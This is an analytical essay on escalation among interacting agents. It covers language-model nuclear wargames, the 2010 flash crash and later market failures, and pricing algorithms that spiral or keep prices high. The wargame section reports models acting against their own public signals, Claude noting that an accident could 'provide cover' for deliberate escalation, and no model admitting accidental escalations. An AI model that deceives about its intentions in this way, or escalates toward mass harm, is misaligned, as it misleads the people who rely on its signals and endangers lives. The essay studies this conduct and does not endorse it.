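In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The study appeared in February 2026, and all three models now have successors.

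On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal announced what the model would do, but the action could differ. Models picked from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number that the models did not see. All-out conventional war counted as 100, a limited nuclear strike as 450, a threat to destroy cities as 850, and strategic nuclear war as 1,000.

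Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn. Signals therefore came too late to warn the opponent, but they left a record of whether the sender did what it said it would. The side with the higher-ranked action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at or above 125, the level at which a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that action with one up to three steps higher. The program reported the accident only to the side whose action it had replaced.

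| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal (within 50 points) | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Action went beyond signal | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
| Action fell short of signal | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Opponent's action minus forecast, on average | −6 | −55 | +43 |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |
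| Games with an action at 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games with an action at 850 or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games with strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's actions matched its stated intentions most often, but it predicted more restraint from others than they showed, while Gemini predicted less. The last row needs a correction because GPT-5.2's 14% comes from two games in which an accident raised its choice (950 in one, 725 in the other) to 1,000. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war.

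News reports focused on another figure, that 95% of the games involved nuclear weapons. This counts any game in which either side took an action at 450 or above, even if it only threatened cities and fired nothing. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post criticising the study, notes that even the most aggressive model took such actions at most 11% of the time. The two figures are compatible because an average game contained about 31 actions. If each had an independent 10% chance of reaching that level, 96% of games would include at least one.

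Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent de-escalate. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an action at 125 or above, and either 18% or 14% of the time after one at 450 or above, depending on which of Payne's counts is used. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The scoring partly explains this, because a side that de-escalated while its opponent stayed at a high level would usually lose territory.

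### Deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, and its average action rose from 78 to 200 points. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline, although its average action barely changed.

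The effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because the scenarios also had different stories. In one scenario with a deadline, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that their governments faced destruction. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a contest over mining rights that had a deadline but no threat to its survival. On the last turn, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover".

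Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested the effect of a known ending more cleanly. Two agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended with the first attack or after ten periods. When the agents did not know how long the game would last, 65% of 80 games ended in war. When they knew there were ten periods, every game did. The rules were otherwise identical, so the increase came from knowing the ending. But these agents were never in a losing position that they might attack to reverse. Their reasoning followed the logic of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

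### Two misreadings

Claude's signals were reliable only while the stakes were low. When its actions stayed below 200 points, they matched its signals 84% of the time. Claude went beyond its signal 70% of the time between 200 and 500 points, and 60% of the time above 500 points. In a serious crisis, an opponent should have treated Claude's signal as a minimum.

GPT-5.2 noticed the gap but explained it differently. On turn 7 of a game about a rising and a declining power, which it went on to lose decisively, it wrote that Claude's behaviour "indicates poor self-calibration", and that Claude either misjudged how others would interpret its choices or could not control its own escalation. Payne calls this projection, since GPT-5.2 mostly kept its word and seems not to have considered that a rival might break its word on purpose. The two explanations call for different responses, because restraint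 may calm a rival that is losing control but invites a calculating one to take more.

The evidence that Claude overshot on purpose is weaker than Payne suggests. In the passage he quotes, Claude explains why it was going far above the action it had forecast for its opponent, not why it was going above its own signal, and the prompt required that kind of explanation. Accidents may also have inflated the figures. In a turn-by-turn record of one game, Payne lists the level after an accident as the action taken. If his consistency figures do the same, accidents could account for as many as 46 of the roughly 105 overshoots by all three models. They cannot account for every overshoot, because Claude once signalled 175 and acted at 850, a jump of six steps, and an accident adds at most three. GPT-5.2 could also reach the better explanation, writing on turn 19 of a game with the same theme that Claude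 would "jump rungs when it suits them".

GPT-5.2's rivals used its earlier restraint to predict what it would do near a deadline. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was about one point short of victory. It wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat suggested that its "resolve may be cracking". Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would conduct a nuclear test as a show of strength, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won.

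Gemini made a similar mistake on turn 19 of a 20-turn game. On the previous turn, GPT-5.2 had signalled 350 but acted at only 80. Gemini forecast an all-out conventional war, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into strategic nuclear war. Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, though he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. Its signal on turn 19 matched its action, and the record would look the same if it had changed course only because it ran out of time.

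In both games, the rival had seen how GPT-5.2 played only when there was still time to recover, and used that to predict how it would play when there wasn't. The same error would mislead a partner of Gemini 3 Pro, which stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's games. A copy of GPT-5.2 might have foreseen GPT-5.2's change in behavior, but Payne's tournament didn't test this, because GPT-5.2 played its own copy only in a game without a deadline.

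Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. Claude noted that an accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate escalation. Opponents treated accidents as aggression, much as the spiral model describes. An admission might not have helped much, since a state that had escalated on purpose could have made the same excuse.

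### Mixed pairs and copies

These misreadings occurred between different models, but they do not show that mixed pairs escalate more than pairs of copies, because only three of the 21 games were between copies and each of those three used a different scenario. Claude's game against its copy ended in seven turns, after one side threatened the other's cities. Gemini's ended in nine. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns, and neither escalated past announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

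GPT-5.2 played its copy in a scenario about keeping allies' trust, which mixed pairs also played. The highest action was 125 when GPT-5.2 played its copy and 575 when it played Claude. Claude never played its copy in this scenario, but the two copies reached 850 in another one. If they had also reached 850 here, the average for the uniform pairs would be about 488. The mixed pair would be 87 points above that, which is less than one step on that part of the scale. With one game per pairing, a difference of this size means very little.

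Models reached strategic nuclear war three times, always in games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. But 18 of the 21 games paired different models, so three wars spread at random would all fall in such games about 63% of the time. A proper test would play every scenario many times with all six pairings of the three models, including each model against itself.

Copies of the same model can escalate conflicts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight nations over 14 days, with one model controlling all eight. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without safety training, all long outdated. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Even in a scenario with no initial conflict, the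 average score with GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. Military capacity grew with every model, although the nations could also disarm.

The nations had different histories and aims, and some wanted to change the world order. They could come into conflict without any difference in training, like the agents that had to rewrite one program in three languages. Rivera and colleagues did not mix models, so their results show that agents can escalate without differences between models, but not whether such differences would have made the escalation worse.

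Chupilkin also paired each model with a copy of itself, using GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. In the basic version of his game, nearly every war began in the first period, before either agent had done anything the other could misread. The agents attacked because of what they expected. Allowing public messages reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%. Almost all the remaining wars also began in the first period, before either agent had received a message, so the prospect of talking seems to have mattered more than anything the agents said.

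Copies of the same model may also be less predictable to each other than expected. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in 76 escalation scenarios. They repeated each prompt five times with the options in a random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. A model that predicted its opponent's choice from what it would choose in the same position could therefore often be wrong, even if the opponent were a copy of itself.

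A single government could benefit from mixing models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had eight models bargain over Greenland, argues that an advisory system built on one model concentrates that model's geopolitical bias, and that using several different models would provide a check. But advisers who disagree can compare their views before anyone acts, which opponents in a crisis cannot do.

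### People facing machines

Decision-makers differ even more when one is a person and the other is a machine. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, describe a wargame in which players commanded autonomous military systems. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, which an opponent could easily misunderstand. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. This was a judgement based on an exploratory game that involved no language models and took place before today's models existed.

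Restraint can also fail as a signal. In NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), an AI-led US security council acted more cautiously than a human-led one. China invaded Taiwan in the game against the AI-led council but backed down in the game against the human-led one. Each version was played only once, so chance could explain the difference. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by contrast, language models in a simulated US–China crisis were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, according to Payne's summary. Neither result justifies a general rule about whether AI or humans would be more warlike.

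### What role-play can show

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models provide data about the models, not about how people would act in a nuclear crisis. That is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict human wars. The objection matters less for studying how AI agents treat each other, but a model that plays a fictional leader may still behave differently in real work.

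The rules of the game may produce much of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers in which the AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They made only a few runs and say they can't tell whether the lack of assigned objectives or the free choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's. Principals usually give working agents objectives, so if objectives cause the escalation, the danger remains, but the people who set them could do more to reduce it.

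Panda and Reddie suspect that the escalation comes from the training texts instead, because writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve at length and backing down only briefly. Models from different makers learn from many of the same texts, so this bias would affect both copies of one model and pairs of different models.

The wording of a prompt can also change how honest a model appears. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku on three descriptions of the same bluffing game. The description strongly affected how often they bluffed, and the effect differed between the models. The size of the effect is uncertain because each combination was tested in only ten games. Even so, Claude's tendency to overshoot and GPT-5.2's honesty may partly depend on how Payne described the crisis.

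In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026), Payne says that language models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve. He does not claim that governments will let the models launch missiles, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A person could catch a model's misreading, but Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to follow the models' advice with little thought.

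Nor does a spiral require a story about war. The agents in Anthropic's migration experiment fell into one over an ordinary programming task.

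## Trading algorithms, differences in speed and flash crashes

Unlike the models in the crisis games, which formed some wrong beliefs about their rivals, most trading algorithms form no beliefs about rivals. They react to prices, volumes and their own holdings, often within thousandths of a second. A spiral can still develop among them, as it did in US markets on 6 May 2010.

### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

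Staff at the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that year. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report at length. The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that was worth about $50,000.

Prices had been volatile all day and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it already owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. Pacing sales by volume is normally a cautious choice, because a busy market usually has more buyers.

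High-frequency traders were among the first to buy. These firms' programs trade many times a second and seldom hold large positions for long. Long-term investors and arbitrageurs also bought. The arbitrageurs sold the matching shares while buying E-minis, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Shortly before the price reached its lowest point, they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts, competing with the fund's program for the remaining buyers. They also bought and resold contracts among themselves, which the joint report calls a "hot-potato" effect. In 14 seconds just before 2:45:28, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

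By 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had fallen by nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had been before the fall.

Some individual shares fared worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Accenture's shares went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 within about four minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016).

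### Volume that feeds on itself

The fund's program used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. But when fast traders pass the same contracts around, volume rises without any new long-term buyers. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, states that this hot-potato trading sped up the program.

A toy model shows how strong the effect could be. Let $S_t$ be the number of contracts the program sells in minute $t$, and let each of them change hands $k$ times within that minute, counting the first sale. Let $B$ be all the other trading. The program then sells

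$$S_{t+1} = 0.09\,(kS_t + B)$$

contracts in the next minute. If $0.09k$ is less than 1, sales level off at $0.09B/(1-0.09k)$. If it is greater than 1, which happens when $k$ is above about 11, each minute's sales exceed the last and they grow without limit, or in practice until the order is complete. The table assumes other trading of 6,000 contracts a minute.

| Times each contract changes hands | Sales in minute 1 | Minute 5 | Minute 10 | Eventually |
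|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 540 | 660 | 660 | 660 |
| 5 | 540 | 960 | 980 | 980 |
| 9 | 540 | 1,850 | 2,500 | 2,840 |
| 12 | 540 | 3,170 | 7,820 | No limit |

This illustration leaves out prices, but the real figures give a rough idea of where 6 May belongs in the table. On the three previous days, the market traded an average of about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken about two hours and 20 minutes to finish. The seller actually finished in about 19 minutes, according to the times in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

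In the 13 minutes before the pause, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,700 a minute. If it kept to its 9% target, total volume must have been about 30,000 a minute. Subtracting the usual 5,900 leaves about nine extra contracts traded for each one the program sold. Even if the program had caused all of this extra trading, $k$ would have averaged about 9, below the threshold. It certainly didn't cause all of it, since the day was already turbulent before 2:32. Feedback could therefore have made the selling up to five times as fast. There is no sign of the runaway case in these averages, though $k$ may have been higher for a few seconds near the end.

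The program's later sales are a bigger problem for any explanation based on selling alone. After the pause, it sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in roughly six minutes, at more than twice its earlier pace, while the price was rising. The main change was that buyers had returned.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They searched more than 15,000 accounts for those that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. They classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as Market Makers. Each High Frequency Trader traded about 30 times as often as a Market Maker.

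They then compared how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second. The relationship during the fall was statistically the same as on the three previous days for the fast traders, but it changed for the slower market makers, and some of their accounts did not trade at all on 6 May.

Early drafts of this study said that fast traders' selling appeared to have made the crash worse, and people often cite the study as evidence of this. The published version does not make that claim and says that their trading pattern did not change. Both statements can be true, because a rule such as "sell when holdings reach the limit" can be harmless on a normal day but worsen a fall when nobody else is buying.

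In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, while the fast traders could hold about 4,000. Kyle concludes that the fast traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. The traders could still have affected its timing by absorbing the first sales and then adding to later ones.

The trade records also show how faster traders benefit from their speed on ordinary days. If news raises the value of a contract by one tick, the smallest possible price step, a faster trader can buy at the old price before a slower trader cancels an offer to sell at that price. On the three days before the crash, High Frequency Traders did 34% of all the buying that accepted an existing offer. Their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts bought at the old price before the best offer rose, and 15% for the first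 100 at the new price. The slower market makers' share was 7% overall and 9% just before a rise.

Losing such trades gives slower firms a reason to withdraw when prices start to move quickly, which would help explain why they changed their behaviour on 6 May. The study doesn't establish that they withdrew for this reason. Its data record completed trades to the nearest second and leave out cancelled orders, so they don't identify which firms were too slow to cancel. The fast traders' share of volume also fell that day, from 34% to 29%, a larger drop than the market makers' (10.5% to 9%), although total trading more than doubled.

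### Broken links, false orders and late prices

According to FOW, Waddell & Reed objected that the market normally absorbs orders of this size easily. Its order made up about 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, which Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME Group, put at 5.7 million contracts. Other explanations therefore involve an existing problem in the market that allowed the order to do much damage.

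Arbitrageurs normally keep the E-mini's price in line with that of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades on the stock exchanges. If the E-mini is cheaper, they buy it and sell SPY, so a seller of E-minis indirectly reaches SPY's buyers too. In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) found that this trading broke down shortly before the crash, which left the program selling the fund's E-minis to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone. They estimate that the breakdown cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen adds that the E-mini was at one point offered at more than 1% below what buyers of SPY were bidding.

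Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and the order of events doesn't establish the cause. Arbitrageurs may have stopped trading because prices were already moving too fast to trade both sides safely. But their explanation fits the shares that fell to absurd prices. The 2012 study described in CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* found that how widely a security's trading was split among venues helped explain its extreme price moves.

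Prosecutors blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for part of the crash. Sarao was spoofing, which means placing orders he planned to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), a program kept several very large sell orders a few price steps away from the market and moved them whenever the price moved. It changed the orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May, but sold only 81 contracts. The orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the order book. Sarao admitted that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

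That admission does not show that the spoofing caused the crash. Sarao's program cancelled the orders at 2:40, a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues also estimated the usual effect of such orders on prices, using 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011. Adding 2,400 contracts to the sell side at the distances Sarao favoured was associated with a price fall of at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds, compared with about 500 basis points in the crash. An average over mostly calm days could understate the effect in a market with few buyers left. Aldrich and colleagues also concede they cannot rule out that some algorithms watched those distant orders and withdrew because of them.

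Aldrich and colleagues also found that the delay in published SPY prices began to grow around the start of the crash, so traders who relied on the public feed saw increasingly old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the trades as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The recovery also started shortly after the five-second pause, which is usually thought to have caused it. Aldrich and colleagues treat the finding as preliminary, because heavy trading may simply have caused the delay.

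These accounts can all be partly true. In each one, traders with different rules, information and speeds had come to depend on each other, and some of them left the market at the same time.

### Changing the mix of traders

The events of 6 May can't be rerun with different participants, so Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which the participants can be changed. A slower trader, who represents everyone outside high-frequency trading, buys, sells and places orders at random. Two fast traders follow the same rule. If the price has fallen by at least two ticks over the last two steps, a fast trader sells to everyone bidding the best price, then offers to sell at that price and to buy one tick lower. If the price has risen, it does the reverse.

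Each run covered about 17 minutes of trading, and a move of more than 5%, up or down, within roughly one minute counted as a crash. Aldrich and colleagues varied the slower trader's share of turns and ran each mix 100 times. In a second version, they tilted the slower trader's orders towards selling to imitate the fund's program.

| Turns taken by the slower trader | Runs with a crash | Runs with a crash, extra selling |
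|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 20% | 72% | 85% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |

Mixing slower and faster traders added little or no danger of its own in the simulation. Nearly every run crashed with almost no slower trading, and none did with 80% slower trading. If markets with only fast traders always crash and markets with only slower traders never do, averaging predicts that an even mix will crash half the time. The simulated figure is 53%. At 70% slower trading, averaging predicts 30% and the simulated figure is 11%. The danger came from two fast traders with the same rule, each of which sold again in response to the other's sales.

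An important gap, however, is that the simulation does not model why slower traders withdraw. Its slower trader never reacts to the price, and the experimenters set its share of turns in advance, so the simulation shows only how much harm follows from a withdrawal. In 2010 the slower participants withdrew while prices were falling. A difference between the groups could matter at that point, if the fast traders' behavior drives the others away and leaves the fast traders trading with each other.

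Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* likewise emphasizes similarity, arguing that the firms buying from Waddell & Reed used similar algorithms and so pushed prices in the same direction. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used show trades and holdings but not algorithms, so nobody outside the firms can confirm how similar the algorithms were.

### Crashes within a second

If interaction among fast algorithms is dangerous in itself, smaller crashes ought to be common. In a 2013 article in *Scientific Reports*, Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 sudden crashes and rises, or "ultrafast extreme events", in US shares between 2006 and 2011. They counted a crash when a share's price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds, and they counted rises in the same way. People can hardly react so quickly, so Johnson and colleagues argued that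 markets behave differently once only machines are fast enough to take part. Their model also attributes price jumps to similarity among the machines, because many machines choose among few strategies and a price jumps when a crowd of them picks the same one.

The count is weaker evidence than it appears, because a single order can produce the same pattern. US share orders must normally respect the best price displayed on any exchange. An intermarket sweep order lets a trader take many price levels on one exchange at once, if the trader also sends orders to the other exchanges showing better prices. When few buyers are waiting, one large sweep can push a price down ten steps in a fraction of a second while every other algorithm does nothing. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) examined several thousand such small crashes and traced about two thirds of them to sweep orders. They blamed the order-routing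 rules and the splitting of trade across exchanges.

Their finding doesn't rule out interaction in the remaining third, and a firm may send a sweep in response to what other algorithms have just done. But the 18,520 events cannot be treated as a count of events caused by algorithms reacting to each other.

### Three failures with different causes

On 15 October 2014, prices of US government bonds rose sharply and fell back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. In a joint 2015 report, staff of the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC wrote that such a large rise and reversal without an obvious cause was unprecedented in the market's recent history. No single seller like Waddell & Reed triggered it.

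Banks and fast trading firms made most of the market, and they reacted differently. Banks offered few or no bonds for sale for about six minutes, while the fast trading firms stayed in the market. FIA PTG, the fast firms' trade group, stresses the report's finding that they kept supplying liquidity throughout, which is accurate but also suits its members. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, notes that both groups changed their behaviour, and that the number of waiting orders fell even as volume reached record highs. As in 2010, volume was a poor guide to how much anyone could buy or sell. Jaswal (2015), in *Fixed income markets and 'self-trading'*, also reports that firms trading with themselves accounted for 14.9% of that day's volume in ten-year bonds and 11.5% in the matching futures, mostly because a firm's automated systems traded with each other.

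Prices recovered that morning even though trading never stopped. Since prices can recover without a pause, there is some reason for caution about attributing the 2010 recovery to the five-second pause.

The pound's fall on 7 October 2016 looks more like a problem of timing. Shortly after midnight in London, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar and regained most of that within minutes. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found several causes rather than one. Few people were trading at that hour. Banks that had sold currency options had to sell pounds as the price fell, and so did clients who had left orders to sell below a set price. When the futures exchange in Chicago paused trading in sterling, some programs elsewhere lost the price they used as a reference and stopped quoting. The pause protected the Chicago market but contributed to the loss of quotes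 elsewhere, because the programs there had not been built to handle it.

The case of Knight Capital, a US broker, shows that trading software can cause large losses without any mismatch between firms. On 1 August 2012, Knight's order system sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded some 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC, technicians had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The new software reused an old flag in the order messages. On the eighth server, that flag activated an abandoned function, which no longer registered when an order had been filled and so kept sending more.

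Knight would have lost the money whether other firms' algorithms were identical or all different. But there was a small failure of grounding inside the firm, because the same signal meant one thing on seven servers and another on the eighth, and no server could detect the difference. This was much like the failure of the two Grok copies that read the same coordinates in opposite order.

### Language models as traders

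Central banks now ask whether AI agents would make such episodes more likely. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described two hypothetical dangers. Firms that rely on the same few models could take similar positions and then sell together, as funds with similar strategies did in August 2007. A model trained to make profits could also learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it.

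Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated a classic laboratory study of herding with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people do, which is somewhat reassuring. When explicitly instructed to maximise profit, however, they herded in situations where herding is profitable in theory. How similarly such traders behave may therefore depend on the wording of their instructions as well as on the model.

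Henning, Camerer and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the effect of differences between agents. They used a market game in which the true value of an asset is known but human players still tend to produce bubbles. In some markets every trader was a copy of one language model, and in others several models competed. Prices generally stayed near the true value and bubbles were weak. The models also varied less in strategy than people did, so a market of models from different makers may be less diverse than it appears.

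Lopez-Lira (2025) varied strategy instead, telling language models to trade as value investors, trend followers or market makers. The simulated markets produced both sensible prices and bubbles. The agents followed their instructed strategy even when it lost money. This makes them predictable, but the fund's program behaved the same way in 2010, when it kept selling regardless of price.

None of these experiments tested an advantage in speed, because the agents took turns. They also all used models that newer ones have since replaced. Language models usually take seconds to answer, which is far too slow to compete with high-frequency traders for an outdated offer. They are more likely to decide what to buy or sell and leave the execution to faster programs. Such a market would again combine slow agents making large trades with fast traders that hold very little, and an experiment on flash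 crashes would need to include both.

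## Pricing algorithms: runaway prices, unequal speed and collusion

Prices can also spiral upwards, sometimes slowly. In April 2011, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fruit-fly development, reached $23,698,655.93 on Amazon because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other.

### The $23.7 million textbook

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes what happened when a colleague tried to buy a genetics textbook on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but a seller called profnath wanted $1,730,045.91 for a new one. A second seller, bordeebook, wanted $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Eisen kept checking the page and found that profnath's program set its price once a day to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its price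 to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Each cycle therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days. The recorded prices fit this closely. Two cycles raise bordeebook's first price to the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw at the end of the next day, and eight more raise it to the peak on 18 April. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. Under the same two rules, bordeebook's price would take about 51 more cycles, or seven weeks, to return to its peak.

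Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath's rule kept its price slightly below the competition. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and would have bought profnath's copy to fill an order, so its own price had to cover that cost. But neither program capped its price or checked whether anyone would pay it.

In general, if one program charges $a$ times its rival's price and the other charges $b$ times, each cycle multiplies prices by $ab$. Prices explode if $ab$ is greater than 1 and shrink towards zero if it is less. With profnath's rule unchanged, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have been enough for an explosion. Rules that also include a fixed amount can settle at a sensible price. If the programs charge $c + a$ times the rival's price and $d + b$ times the rival's price, and $ab$ is less than 1, the first price settles at

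$$\frac{c + ad}{1 - ab}$$

wherever it starts. Two sellers who each charge $10 plus half the other's price, for example, both end up at $20.

Two copies of bordeebook's rule would have raised prices faster than the mixed pair did, multiplying them by about 1.61 per cycle, while two copies of profnath's would have lowered them by about 0.3% per cycle. The mixed pair's growth factor is exactly the geometric mean of the two matched pairs' factors.

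### Higher prices from unequal speed

Pricing programs that react to each other can raise prices even when the prices settle. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose program always undercuts a rival by $3. The rival then has little reason to lower its own price, because no cut will make it the cheaper shop. The undercutting can therefore keep prices high, even though it looks like fierce competition.

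Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that a difference in speed has the same effect. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells $1 - p + 0.5r$ units, where $p$ is its own price and $r$ its rival's. A shop's profit is $p(1 - p + 0.5r)$, which is highest at

$$p = 0.5 + 0.25r$$

If both shops set their prices at the same time, this condition holds for both at 0.667, and each earns 0.444.

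Now suppose that one shop can change its price only once a week, while the other always reacts at once. The slow shop knows that its rival will answer any price $p$ with $0.5 + 0.25p$. Putting this in place of $r$ makes the slow shop's profit

$$p(1.25 - 0.875p)$$

which is highest at 0.714. The fast shop then charges 0.679. Both prices have gone up because a price cut now wins fewer customers. When the slow shop cuts its price by 4 cents, the fast one follows by 1 cent and takes some of them back.

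A modest advantage in speed produces most of this effect. The table assumes that customers arrive evenly through the week.

| Fast shop's price changes per week | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.690 | 0.672 | 0.446 | 0.452 |
| 7 | 0.707 | 0.677 | 0.446 | 0.458 |
| No limit | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |

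Each shop does what is best for itself and neither punishes the other, so they are not colluding. If they did collude, both would charge 1 and earn 0.5.

In financial markets, slower traders have reason to withdraw because faster ones trade against their outdated offers. In the shop example, the slower shop also gains from the difference in speed, though less than its rival. If it bought equally fast software, both prices would fall back to 0.667. In a similar example by Brown and MacKay, a shop that is as fast as its rival would give up as much as 8% of its profit to become slower. Differences in speed between shops may therefore last even when fast software is cheap.

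Prices can rise further if both shops commit to rules for responding to each other. In that example, sales are $1 - p + r$, and customers start to drop out once both prices exceed 1.5. If both programs charge 1 plus a third of the rival's price, prices settle at 1.5, the price a cartel would charge. Neither shop can gain by changing its rule, because if it cut its price, the other program would cut its own price by a third as much. A regulator who read the code would find a simple formula with no threat or agreement in it.

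Brown and MacKay also collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drugs at five large US online retailers, from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers changed prices at any hour, one only early in the morning, and two only on Sundays, just after midnight. Compared with the fastest retailer, the other hourly retailer charged about 7% more for identical products, the daily retailer 10% more, and the weekly retailers 28% and 33% more. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two hourly retailers changed theirs for the same product more often over the next three days, by 13% and 34% relative to their averages.

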